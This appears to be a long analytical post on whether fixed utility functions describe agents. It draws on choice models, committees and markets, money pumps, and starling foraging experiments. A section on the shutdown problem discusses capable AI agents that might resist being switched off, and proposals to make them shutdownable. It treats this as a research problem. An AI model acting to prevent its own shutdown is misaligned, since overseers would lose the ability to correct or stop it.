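Real agents often choose differently when they face the same options twice. A diner might choose leek soup over tomato soup on 60% of days. A function that ranks leek above tomato is wrong on the other 40%, and so are most simple functions. Random utility models deal with this by adding noise. Each soup has a fixed utility, a random amount is added to it at every choice, and the diner picks the soup with the higher total. In a common version, the logit model, the probability of choosing A over B is

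P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

Suppose the diner also chooses tomato over onion on 80% of days. Her odds are then 3 to 2 for leek over tomato and 4 to 1 for tomato over onion. In the logit model these odds multiply, which gives 6 to 1 for leek over onion, or about 86%. Only differences in utility matter, so we can set onion at 0, which puts tomato at 1.39 and leek at 1.79. These two numbers predict all three percentages, and with ten soups, nine numbers would predict 45 percentages, one for each pair.

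If she chooses leek over onion on 70% of days, the logit model fails, and so does any other model whose noise affects every pair of soups equally. In these models, the probability of a choice depends only on the gap between two utilities. The gap between leek and onion is the sum of the other two gaps, so she should choose leek over onion more than 80% of the time. These models all require strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

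Real choices often violate strong stochastic transitivity. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against a rectangle of similar shape but only 67% of the time against one of a different shape. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles, so strong stochastic transitivity requires those two rates to be the same. The violation arises because areas are harder to compare when the shapes differ, even though every inmate had the same fixed goal of finding the larger area. Such a violation is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that an agent has no fixed utility function.

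He and Natenzon study a model that allows for this:

P(A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)).

Here d measures how different the two options are, and F turns larger values into higher probabilities. The more the options differ, the closer the choice comes to a coin toss. They prove that some model of this form fits if and only if the choices satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. In the soup example, this requires the diner to choose leek over onion more than 60% of the time, the lower of her two earlier percentages, so 70% is enough. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only 50%. The choices of female túngara frogs between mating calls also satisfy the moderate version. The frogs chose call B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in 69%.

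The moderate model has a utility for every option and a distance for every pair, so it has more parameters than there are choice percentages to describe. It can still fail, because the distances constrain one another. He and Natenzon measured how much it rules out by counting the possible orderings of the choice probabilities, from most to least lopsided. Moderate transitivity allows two thirds of the orderings that weak transitivity allows when there are three options, less than a quarter when there are four, and less than one in seventeen when there are five. The number of parameters is therefore only a rough guide to how much a model rules out.

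Even a violation of weak stochastic transitivity needs careful reading. Imagine a diner who wakes up each day with one of three rankings, all equally likely:

leek > tomato > onion,
tomato > onion > leek,
onion > leek > tomato.

A diner might choose leek over tomato on two days in three, tomato over onion on two days in three, and onion over leek on two days in three. Her percentages form a cycle, although her ranking is transitive every morning. She would support DragonGod's claim, which concerns a single utility function, because describing her takes three, one for each ranking. But three diners who each kept one of those rankings would produce the same percentages if we pooled their choices. Data from a group of people or animals can therefore suggest a cycle that no member has.

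### Situations that have not come up

A delivery robot takes the river road every day. It may be minimising its travel time, or it may assign utility to passing the river. Both utility functions fit every trip so far and predict the same trip tomorrow, but they predict different routes if someone opens a faster road through the town. A utility description should cover such counterfactual behaviour, meaning what the agent would do in situations that haven't arisen, and an experimenter can often test it by creating the situation. Covering every situation isn't enough by itself, since Shah's function over histories does that too. A wrong function is likely to fail when its domain is restricted and it also has to fit many situations.

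*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes utility functions over the environment, the agent's observations, its internal states and its actions, and uses repeated situations to rule out all functions over a given domain. Suppose the environment is a single switch that the agent can flip or leave alone, and the agent always flips it. If u(on) > u(off), the agent should leave the switch on once it is on. If u(off) > u(on), it should leave the switch off once it is off. The agent does neither, so its utility function cannot range over the environment alone. A function over actions fits, with 1 for flipping and 0 for doing nothing. A function that ranked "on" higher in even seconds and "off" higher in odd seconds would also fit, but it wouldn't be fixed.

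The post extends this to loops in the agent itself. If an agent repeatedly cycles through the same internal states when it could have stayed as it was, a utility function over internal states alone cannot explain why it keeps changing. If the same pairs of internal state and action also recur, this rules out a function over those pairs too. An agent that ever takes two different actions from the same set of options cannot be maximising a function over actions alone.

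A commenter objected that the zero utility function, which every agent maximises, is consistent with all these loops. With u(on) = u(off) = 0, flipping the switch forever is as good as anything else. A footnote in the post had set such ties aside as having "measure 0", meaning that two utilities picked at random from a continuous range would almost never be equal. That isn't much of a reason, because goals aren't picked at random. An agent that wants only paperclips, for example, is indifferent between any two worlds with equally many. A co-author of the post conceded the point but said the argument works if we assume that every course of events has a different utility. He thought this plausible for a complicated function over actions or observations, but not for a simple one over states of the world.

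Random utility models answer the objection better. If both positions of the switch have utility 0 and the noise is independent each time, the agent should flip the switch about half the time. An agent that flips it a hundred times in a row refutes that prediction. Explaining the flips as indifference with ties broken by habit would make the zero function unnecessary, because the habit alone would predict the behavior.

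### Separating goals from errors

A man always loses to his daughter at chess. He may want to win and play badly, or he may want to lose and be good at it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They divided an agent into a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and includes any errors. Together these produce the agent's policy π:

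p(R) = π.

We can observe at most π, and many pairs of p and R produce it. Given any pair, define a reversed planner −p that does with each goal what p would do with the opposite goal. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

So a perfectly rational agent that wants R behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational agent that wants the opposite in every situation, including counterfactual ones. Testing the man in more games would not help, and asking him would help only if we assume that he answers honestly.

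Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward doesn't work either. One pair, as in Shah's construction, combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. Another combines a planner that ignores its goal and follows the policy with a reward of 0 everywhere. Both are barely longer to describe than the policy itself, and no pair can be much shorter, because every pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases contains more information than that, so a preference for simplicity would tend to select against it.

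They concluded that we need additional assumptions about what counts as an error, which observation alone cannot supply. The logit model assumes that an agent more often picks the option with the higher utility. Given that assumption, the diner who picks leek over tomato 60% of the time likes leek better. If we assumed instead that she more often picks the soup she likes less, the same percentages would fit with all her utilities reversed. More specific assumptions can also give us predictions to test. If we assume that the inmates made mistakes because some shapes are hard to compare, their accuracy should improve when we give them a ruler. Besides choices, brain recordings may also provide evidence about what an agent values.

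This problem affects DragonGod's claim less than claims about what an agent really wants, because DragonGod's claim is only about how well a function describes decisions. If two accounts of the chess player predict the same moves, they describe his decisions equally well. But errors still matter to the test, because anyone whose function makes a wrong prediction can say the agent made a mistake. If we predict that the polite guest will leave the last slice of cake and she eats it, we could call that a lapse. But if we had said beforehand that she lapses at about one dinner in twenty, and she eats the last slice at ten dinners out of twenty, we would have to give up the function.

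## A market whose choices depend on the path taken

Nobody can reliably take money out of an efficient market for nothing, because traders compete away easy profits. Coherence arguments suggest that a system nobody can exploit must maximise some utility function, so John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, looked for the utility function of a financial market. He found that even ideal financial markets are not expected utility maximisers, as he recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Economists call this result the nonexistence of a representative agent.

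In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth explained it with a committee that shares a pizza and changes the topping only if no member objects. A sequel he wrote with David Lorell, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), makes the two of them the committee and gives each of them utilities. Three of the toppings are enough here:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
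| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they accept a swap from mushroom to pepperoni and refuse the reverse. John vetoes any swap to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap away from it. If a waiter keeps offering them every topping, they end with pepperoni when they start with mushroom, but they keep anchovy when they start with it.

Now suppose a single function u over toppings describes the committee. It swaps mushroom for pepperoni and never back, so u(pepperoni) > u(mushroom). It refuses to swap mushroom and anchovy in either direction. If one of them had the higher utility, the committee would accept one of those swaps, so the two must be equal. The same goes for anchovy and pepperoni. That gives

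u(mushroom) = u(anchovy) = u(pepperoni),

which contradicts u(pepperoni) > u(mushroom).

The committee isn't indifferent between mushroom and anchovy either. If it were, it would trade mushroom for anchovy plus ten cents, but John would still veto that unless ten cents made up for the anchovies. The committee's preferences are therefore incomplete, and the usual sign of this is that a small bonus doesn't settle the choice.

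A set of two utility functions, David's and John's, does fit the committee's choices. The committee accepts a swap if it lowers neither man's utility and refuses it otherwise. With three toppings, this description is no shorter than a list of the choices, because the two functions contain six numbers and there are six possible swaps. With ten toppings, twenty numbers would be enough to determine the choices on ninety swaps. Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many outcomes, provided they contain no cycles. The pizza example needs at least two members. A "weak" utility function can also rank pepperoni above mushroom and put anchovy anywhere, but it predicts only the swap the committee accepts, not the ones it refuses.

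The economist Robert Aumann, who studied incomplete preferences in 1962, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes that remark and drops the axiom. Under its remaining assumptions, a family of utility functions, often infinite, represents an agent's preferences between uncertain options.

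### Where the path comes in

The committee's answer depends only on its present pizza and the latest offer, but a market's choices can also depend on its past. Suppose Ann keeps three quarters of her wealth in shares and the rest in bonds, while Bob keeps one quarter in shares. They start with $50 each and bet each other $30 on an election. If Ann wins, she has $80 and Bob has $20, and together they hold $65 in shares. If Bob wins, they hold $35 in shares. Their total wealth is $100 either way, and we can assume that prices are the same too. A single investor with $100 and one utility function over portfolios would buy the same portfolio both times, unless the investor was indifferent between the two.

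The distribution of wealth is a hidden state that outsiders can't infer from prices. *Selection processes for subagents* (2022) notes that a market can reach very different equilibria depending on who was rich at the start, and that in each equilibrium, no further trade would be acceptable to everyone involved.

A single function fit the coffee drinker once the outcomes included tiredness, but none fits the market even when the outcomes include the distribution of wealth. The two results of the bet are (80, 20) and (20, 80), with Ann's wealth first. Ann would never agree to move from the first to the second, and Bob would never agree to move back. An extra dollar for each of them in the first result wouldn't change that, so they wouldn't trade in either direction between (81, 21) and (20, 80). Yet both would agree to move from (80, 20) to (81, 21). This is the same pattern that ruled out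 a single function in the pizza problem, with (20, 80) in place of the anchovies.

DragonGod exempted such systems from the claim, and said in one comment that Wentworth's subagents came very close to an ideal model of agency. Elsewhere in the comments under *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, however, DragonGod argued that people are not fixed committees either, because human preferences change over time and become stronger or weaker with the context.

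The market therefore fits the claim as worded, since no single fixed function describes it. But it gives little support to DragonGod's alternative, in which contextual values replace fixed goals, because every trader may have a fixed utility function. Someone who knew those functions and everyone's wealth could predict the trades. Wentworth suspected that people are similar. If we could read preferences from a complete map of a human brain, he would bet on finding several optimisers negotiating with one another rather than a single one.

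### Losing breakfast by way of the mountains

Critics say that incomplete preferences lead to losses. Suppose a woman is choosing between three holidays. Option A is a week by the sea with breakfast, A-minus is the same week without breakfast, and B is a week in the mountains. She prefers A to A-minus but can't rank B against either.

She has booked A when a travel agent offers her B in exchange. Nothing in her preferences rules out the trade, so she accepts. The agent then offers her A-minus for B, and she accepts for the same reason. She is back at the sea but without breakfast, which she ranks below A, although she never chose an option she liked less than the one she gave up. This is a money pump for incomplete preferences. Unlike the one for the fruit cycle, her preferences permit the loss but don't compel it, so she could have kept A.

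The pizza committee would have kept A, since it refuses any swap that a member dislikes. But this rule can also block improvements. Suppose the committee has mushroom and can get pepperoni only by taking anchovy first. John vetoes the anchovy, so they keep the mushroom pizza although both members would rather have pepperoni. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), one speaker concedes that a system can avoid being money-pumped without having a utility function, but adds the requirement that it should not pass up free money. The speaker who represents Wentworth replies that competition puts anyone who can be drained of resources at a disadvantage, but that there is no similarly compelling reason to avoid choices that depend on the path taken.

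The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. This rule protects the holidaymaker. She turns down A when she swaps it for B, so she then refuses A-minus, which is worse than A, and goes to the mountains. The rule never makes her act against her preferences, because she has no preference between B and A-minus.

It does make her choices depend on history. If she had booked the mountains from the start, she would have been free to swap B for A-minus, but she gave up A to get B, so she can't. Her booking and the offer are the same in both cases, so a function over holidays can't explain the difference. Its inputs would have to include at least the options she has turned down, or her memory of them.

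A commenter who had written a book on money pumps thought the agent had no reason to follow the rule. The commenter held that a choice should depend only on what an agent can still get, and by the time of the second offer, A is gone and A-minus is no worse than anything still available. The commenter also pointed out that the agent could escape the pump by completing her preferences, so the wish to escape it doesn't favour Thornley's rule. Thornley replied that he was not trying to show what is rational. He was answering the argument that advanced AI systems will avoid sure losses and will therefore have complete preferences, which he said doesn't follow because the rule also avoids those losses. That seems right to me, but it leaves open whether a real system would follow the rule or complete its preferences.

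*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends the idea from single swaps to plans. Under its rule, the agent considers the plans that are still available and currently acceptable, and chooses any that was not previously worse than another such plan. The post proves that an agent following this rule, reasoning backwards from the end of its plans, neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

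In 2023, the philosopher Adam Bales examined the wider argument that sophisticated AI systems will probably maximise expected utility, because they would otherwise be vulnerable to series of trades that guarantee a loss. He concluded that the argument fails, but that its failure suggests more plausible arguments. He recommended using several models of advanced AI side by side, and thought it is sometimes more useful to ask what goals a system will develop than to model exactly how it decides. A commenter on Thornley's work doubted that anyone would be around to offer a superintelligence such contrived trades.

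### Can we observe a missing preference?

Thornley's interest comes from the shutdown problem, which is how to build capable AI agents that neither resist being switched off nor try to bring it about. An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer either a longer run or a shorter one, and even a slight bonus to one of them would break an exact tie. An agent that has no preference between runs of different lengths would not give anything up to change how long it runs.

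*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind Thornley's argument that many agents would try to prevent shutdown. The agents have preferences over histories, but one assumption makes them indifferent between histories that differ only in what they did while they could influence the shutdown button. This excludes a preference for blocking the button for its own sake, which is the sort of preference Shah's construction uses.

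*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) defines preferences by how predictable an agent's choices are, so that a missing preference can be detected from behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. The proposed agents have preferences between runs of the same length but none between short and long runs. According to the paper, no agent of this kind maximises the expectation of a single real-valued utility function.

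Random choice alone doesn't establish that, because an agent would also choose randomly between two equally good soups. The evidence comes from combining choices. Suppose an agent picks short run S over long run L 80% of the time, and L over a worse short run S-minus 80% of the time. In the logit model, these 4-to-1 odds multiply to 16 to 1 for S over S-minus, so the agent should still pick S-minus about 6 times in 100. An agent that never picks it doesn't fit a logit model with a single utility function.

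A single function can do better if the noise differs from pair to pair, as it did for the inmates who compared rectangles. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a person with two competing utility functions who has to choose anyway. She takes a weighted average of them,

v = t·v₁ + (1 − t)·v₂,

and the variability of her choice between x and y is proportional to how much the two functions disagree about the gap between them:

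σ(x, y) = τ·|(v₁(x) − v₁(y)) − (v₂(x) − v₂(y))|.

If the two functions are David's and John's utilities, weighted equally, the averages are 1.5 for mushroom, 2 for anchovy and 2.5 for pepperoni. Both functions put pepperoni 1 above mushroom, so the variability is zero and she always picks pepperoni over mushroom. Anchovy is 2 above mushroom for David and 1 below it for John. These differences are 3 apart, while the averages differ by only 0.5, so she picks between anchovy and mushroom almost at random unless τ is small.

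One fixed function therefore describes which topping she tends to choose. But we need both original functions to work out how reliably she chooses it, so the noise in the description still contains the second function. The model also applies to a person who has to pick something, whereas the committee can keep the pizza it has, and what it keeps still depends on where it started.

### Whether they would complete their preferences

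Four years after *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth changed his mind. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had convinced him that agents with incomplete preferences can do better by completing them. *Why Not Subagents?* presents the argument, which relies on a contract among the committee's members.

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza on half of their evenings, and someone offers to swap it for anchovy. On the other half they have anchovy, and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. They refuse every time, so David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If John promises not to veto the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto the swap from anchovy to pepperoni, they still end up with anchovy on half of the evenings but get pepperoni instead of mushroom on the rest. David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

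The contract also gives the committee a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. A single utility function over toppings can now describe the committee's choices, and the starting pizza no longer matters in the long run.

If the offers are uneven, the contract needs a coin toss to benefit both men. Suppose the committee starts with anchovy on two evenings out of three. Without a contract, David averages 2.33 and John 1.33. The same pair of promises would raise John's average to 2.33 but leave David's unchanged. So they toss a coin when they sign, and David gives up his veto only if it lands heads. Averaged over the toss, they eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. David expects 2.67 and John 1.67.

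Wentworth and Lorell argue that a gain of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either, as with A, A-minus and B. If there are no such trios, a utility function fits the agent's preferences. So an agent has a reason to change its preferences unless a utility function already describes them.

They presented this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous one, and listed its weak points. The members plan ahead when they sign but not when they trade, which makes most sense if a designer or evolution set their preferences in advance. The members also have to expect the same offers, or they may not find odds that suit both. If they plan ahead while trading, a mushroom pizza is worth more early in the evening, when there is still time to exchange it for something better. The completed function would then have to depend on both the topping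 and the time.

The authors also noted that most economists deny that real markets have a representative agent. If those economists are right, someone could earn money by arranging the missing contracts. Large financial markets employ many people to look for such opportunities, so I suspect that many of the gains are smaller than the cost of collecting them.

In a comment under *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule" that refuses any offer a member ranks below the current option. He agreed that this rule leads to avoidable losses but said that other rules don't. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* likewise argues that an agent following the rule it proposes can't predictably do better, by its own preferences, through a different series of actions, which would leave the agent with no use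 for a contract.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that an agent with incomplete preferences somehow picks a plan when someone turns it on, and then acts as though its preferences were complete. If so, an observer who arrives after that choice could describe the agent with a single utility function, even though nobody could have derived that function from the agent's preferences beforehand. Incomplete preferences would then be poor evidence for DragonGod's claim, which is about how well a function describes decisions.

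Filling the gaps in a ranking also has drawbacks. Some comparisons take a lot of thought, and an agent that fills the gaps arbitrarily may create a cycle, which others can exploit in a way that they could not exploit the gaps. Another of Thornley's commenters suggested that completing the ranking would not be worthwhile for some agents.

### The pill

DragonGod's *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?* (2023) argues that an agent with malleable values would destroy most of what it cares about if it turned itself into a maximiser of one fixed function, and that it might refuse to build such a maximiser for the same reason. This is persuasive if the function is simple. Someone who loves her friends, her garden and chess has good reason to refuse a pill that would leave her wanting only chess. The argument is less persuasive if the function can be as complicated as her values, because it could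 then include all three and specify when each matters most.

A commenter asked whether DragonGod would take a pill that made people slightly more coherent. DragonGod would not, but would take one that weakened a particular desire that interfered with values DragonGod endorsed more. The commenter saw this as a step towards coherence and wondered where a long series of such pills would lead. The commenter thought that cooperating parts of a mind reach their goals more efficiently than parts that obstruct one another, so a small coherent group could gradually win over the rest. DragonGod answered that the parts have different weights in different contexts, so even a cooperating group has no fixed weights to use in a single utility function.

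Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, takes a position between these two. He imagines a mind that cares about dogs in some contexts and diamonds in others. If it daydreams about dogs at work, it may end up with fewer of both, so a way of deciding that avoids this would serve both desires. Turner expects many such minds to settle into maximising expected utility, but calls this a mild statement, because the mind would choose its utility function to serve its existing desires. It would reject a function that foreseeably filled the universe with tiny, barely recognisable dogs. In a remark quoted in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, he compares utility to a measuring stick that is useful in certain situations, and doubts that a mind that starts using it would immediately apply one function in every context. He also thinks that working out what to do in strange situations the mind never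 expects to meet would be wasteful.

A reader asked Turner why the two desires wouldn't agree on one function to represent both, since that would prevent every future conflict. The reader also worried that the desires might choose a bad function by mistake, or that competition might force them to become maximisers before they were ready. If so, they would lose what they value despite having reason to avoid it.

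Competition could also make agents coherent even if none of them wanted to be, as Grace and Yudkowsky argued. *Agency and Coherence* adds that once coherent creatures are common, they exploit the others, which increases the pressure to be coherent. According to the post, most machine learning models are probably under less of this pressure because they train alone.

Speed can favor a less coherent agent. A commenter under the post compared a coherent agent that takes one second per step with a sloppy one that takes 0.99 seconds but makes a mistake on 1% of its steps. In a race of up to 68 steps, the sloppy agent is more likely than not to make no mistakes and finish first.

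## Starlings and locusts that remember how hungry they were

An animal's choices between foods can depend on how hungry it was when it learned about each one. Biologists call this state-dependent valuation. The animal's past hunger is hidden, like the past bets that can affect a market's choices but that nobody could infer from its prices.

In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings* (2004), Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik taught twelve wild-caught starlings to get food by pecking two coloured keys. The birds met one key, which we can call red, only when they were hungry, and the other, green, only after the researchers had fed them. Both keys gave identical food, and the birds had the same number of rewarded trials with each. When the researchers later offered both keys together, the birds preferred red.

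In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2005) kept the delay before food from the green key at 10 seconds and set the red key's delay at 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment. The birds strongly preferred red when the delays were equal, less strongly at the intermediate delays, and not at all at 17.5 seconds, so hunger during training made up for an extra wait of 7.5 seconds. The researchers tested the birds both hungry and fed. According to Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, a review mainly of their own laboratory's work, hunger at the time of choosing had no effect on the preference.

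Kacelnik's group found the same pattern in desert locusts. According to *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, the insects preferred food they had eaten when short of energy over food they had eaten when full, no matter how hungry they were during the test.

### What the function has to include

Suppose a utility function ranges over food alone. Both keys give the same food, so the function ranks them equally and predicts that a starling will peck each about half the time. Adding tiredness to the outcomes solved this kind of problem for the coffee drinker, so we might try adding hunger. But on any one trial the bird is equally hungry whichever key it pecks:

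red leads to (food, present hunger),
green leads to (food, present hunger).

The two outcomes are identical, so no function over food and present hunger can rank red above green. If food from the red key takes longer to arrive, a function that assigns higher utility to earlier food ranks green above red.

We could add the key's colour to the utility function and set u(red) > u(green). That fits this bird, but a bird that learned about the green key while hungry would need the opposite function. Neither function predicts what a bird will do with a new key until we have seen the bird choose.

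A better description gives each key a stored value V, which reflects the benefit of its food at the time of learning. Suppose a portion of food is worth 2 to a hungry bird and 1 to a fed one. A simple learning rule moves V part of the way towards the latest benefit after each meal:

new V = old V + α × (benefit − old V),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. After many meals, V is close to 2 for red and close to 1 for green. When both keys light up, the bird pecks the one with the higher V. Its hunger affected the values when it learned them, but has no effect on the comparison now.

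*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes a similar mechanism in the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that help to select actions. In the model, the learning signal depends on how hungry the animal is during training. In *State-dependent valuation learning in fish*, Aw, Holbrook and colleagues (2009) trained banded tetras, which are small fish, both when the fish were hungry and when they were nearly full. The fish preferred the option they associated with hunger, whichever state they were tested in. The model reproduces these choices.

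A single fixed function can describe the starlings once the agent's state includes these memories:

u(key, memory) = the value V that the memory holds for that key.

A function over agent states could fit any behaviour if those states included a complete memory, as Shah's construction showed. This memory holds only one number per key, so the bird's behaviour could contradict the function. Any three stored numbers can be ranked, so the function predicts that the bird's preferences among three keys will be transitive. It also predicts that feeding the bird just before a test will not reverse its preference.

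The delays allow a rough estimate of the stored benefits. The amount of food divided by the delay is a strong predictor of preference, according to Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*. If we replace the amount with the remembered benefit b, indifference between 17.5 and 10 seconds implies

b(red) / 17.5 = b(green) / 10,

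so food from the red key was worth 1.75 times as much. With that ratio, the birds should still prefer red at 12.5 and 15 seconds, but less strongly at 15. The intermediate results fit this reasonably well.

Researchers can estimate the stored values without using the choices they want to explain. Kacelnik's laboratory developed a model that predicts a starling's choices from how quickly it responds to each option when it meets that option alone. If we inferred the values from the choices themselves, one could fairly object that u is trivial, since it only returns a number that a learning rule has already set.

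### What the birds remember

In the 2004 starling experiment, the researchers suggested that animals value a food source by its marginal fitness gain, or how much an extra portion improved their chances of surviving and reproducing. A hungry bird gains more from a meal, so it remembers the source as more valuable.

Pompilio and Kacelnik found that the starlings had not lost track of the delays, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that hunger distorts what the birds perceive. If a hungry starling remembered a 15-second wait as 8 seconds, it would choose the red key by mistake. A fixed utility function over food and delay could then still describe the bird's goals, and false beliefs would account for its odd choices, much as new information about drugs accounted for the guest who stayed at home.

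Pompilio and Kacelnik (2010), in *Context-dependent utility overrides absolute memory as a determinant of choice*, reached a similar conclusion with hunger under control. They trained starlings with two pairs of options, and the birds met the options one at a time:

| Training context | Better option | Worse option |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | A, food after 5 seconds | B, food after 10 seconds |
| The other pair | C, food after 10 seconds | D, food after 20 seconds |

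When they later had to choose between B and C, the birds preferred C, although both took 10 seconds. Kacelnik and colleagues suggest that B had been bad news during training because the alternative was A, whereas C had been good news compared with D. The birds also preferred A to C, so the delay still mattered. In another version, C took 14 seconds and D took 28, and the birds showed no preference between B and C. Yet they preferred B when they had encountered both in the same context, so they could tell 10 seconds from 14. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik repeated the basic experiment in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* and found the same pattern.

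These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that the birds misremember delays, but weaker evidence about whether food tastes better or seems larger to a hungry animal. They also mean that the stored value has to reflect the other options in training as well as hunger. After training, though, the bird still needs only one number per option.

Another explanation is contrast. Zentall reports in *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort* that pigeons, children and adults prefer rewards that follow harder work, and attributes this to how much the reward improves on what came just before it. Hunger is unpleasant too, so food might seem better after it for the same reason. On this view, the animal remembers how much its situation improved, which may differ from how much the food helped it survive.

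Starlings also prefer rewards they once worked harder for. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes an experiment in which they preferred a signal that had followed sixteen one-metre flights to one that had followed four, although the reward was identical. The birds did not have to fly for it during the test, so they were not choosing to work harder. Kacelnik and colleagues report that when the training options differed in waiting time instead of flights, the birds were indifferent. If a reward becomes more attractive by contrast with anything unpleasant before it, a longer wait should have had the same effect. Flying uses energy as well as time, so the result fits the idea that the birds remember how much they needed the food. It would also fit the contrast explanation if starlings don't much mind waiting.

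Another possible explanation is simpler: a hungry bird pecks sooner after a key lights up and so gets its food sooner. Fox and Kyonka (2014), in *Choice and timing in pigeons under differing levels of food deprivation*, tested whether such differences predict pigeons' choices. Their pigeons preferred the signal they associated with hunger in the first test session but were indifferent in the next. If these differences explained the whole effect, a function over food and total wait would be enough, without including past hunger. In the 2005 experiment, however, hungry starlings would have had to start pecking about 7.5 seconds sooner to make the total waits equal.

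### When hunger looks like inconsistency

Researchers can describe options to people in words, but animals have to learn about them by trying them. If the options are food, this changes how hungry the animals are. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that researchers had overlooked this effect in some reports of irrational choices by animals, including jays and hummingbirds.

In the experiment, starlings chose between a large meal of 5 units of food after 10 seconds and a small meal of 2 units after 4 seconds. Both meals provided half a unit for each second the bird waited before the food arrived. But a 60-second pause followed each meal, so the large meal provided more than twice as much food per minute overall.

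In training and in some of the tests, the birds were also offered a decoy, an inferior option that might change their choice between the other two. One decoy gave 5 units after 20 seconds, and the other gave 1 unit after 4 seconds. Both gave the same low amount of food per second of waiting, but with the pause included, the first gave four times as much food per minute, so birds that trained with it were less hungry.

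The researchers ran three versions of the experiment:

| Birds | What differed between treatments | Preference for the large meal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Extra food, with no decoy | Stronger when the birds ate less (p < 0.008) |
| 6 | The decoy, and so how much the birds ate | Tended to be stronger when the birds ate less (p = 0.06) |
| 6 | The decoy, with extra food to equalise intake | No detectable difference (p = 0.68) |

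In the group without extra food, the birds chose the small meal more often when the 5-unit decoy was available than they did in two-way choices during the other treatment. This violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should not make an existing one more popular. Random utility models satisfy regularity if the menu doesn't affect the utilities or the noise. However, the birds had also eaten different amounts in the two treatments, so the violation isn't clear evidence against a fixed utility function. When the researchers compared two-way and three-way choices within a treatment, where intake was the same, they found no significant violations.

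A fixed function over energy reserves can explain why hunger changed the strength of the preference. Suppose the utility of having r units in reserve is √r, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. For a bird with 4 units, the large meal is better than the small one by

√9 − √6 ≈ 0.55.

For a bird with 16 units, the difference is

√21 − √18 ≈ 0.34.

In the logit model, the hungrier bird picks the large meal about 63% of the time and the other bird about 58%. Both birds have the same utility function, but the hungrier bird loses more utility when it makes a mistake. These numbers are invented, but Schuck-Paim and colleagues proposed a model of the same form.

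With only six birds in each decoy group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the decoy itself. But extra food alone reproduced the effect when there was no decoy, so the case for hunger doesn't rest only on the lack of a difference in one group. Barnett (2007) also looked for breaches of rationality in starlings, in a doctoral thesis on hunger and foraging, and found none. That supports the view that starlings choose consistently, though it doesn't show that hunger caused the earlier inconsistencies.

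Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik worked on two 2004 experiments that seem to support opposite conclusions. In the decoy experiment, a fixed utility function could explain the birds' choices once its domain included their energy reserves. In the experiment with red and green keys, the birds' reserves were the same whichever key they pecked, so the same function could not explain their preference.

Stored values may reconcile the two. The researchers changed the colours between treatments in the decoy experiment, so the birds had to learn the value of each meal again. A bird that learned while it was eating less would have stored a larger difference between the meals, such as 0.55 rather than 0.34, and would prefer the large meal more strongly even if its present hunger had no effect. But the change in preference within sessions suggests that present hunger mattered too. Without extra food to equalise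 intake, the preference for the large meal grew faster during a session in the treatment where the birds ate less. The data came from the last five of twenty sessions, when the stored values should have been fairly settled. A good description of starlings may therefore need both memory and present reserves.

### How well the effect holds up

Much of the evidence for state-dependent valuation comes from Kacelnik's laboratory and its collaborators. Their review counts pigeons among the species that show it, citing *Deprivation level and choice in pigeons* (Vasconcelos and Urcuioli, 2008), which varied hunger to test the contrast explanation. Fox and Kyonka's pigeons showed the preference only briefly. A stored value can change with new experience, so a preference that fades doesn't refute the account. But to predict a bird's choices for more than a session or so, we need to know how quickly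 the values change.

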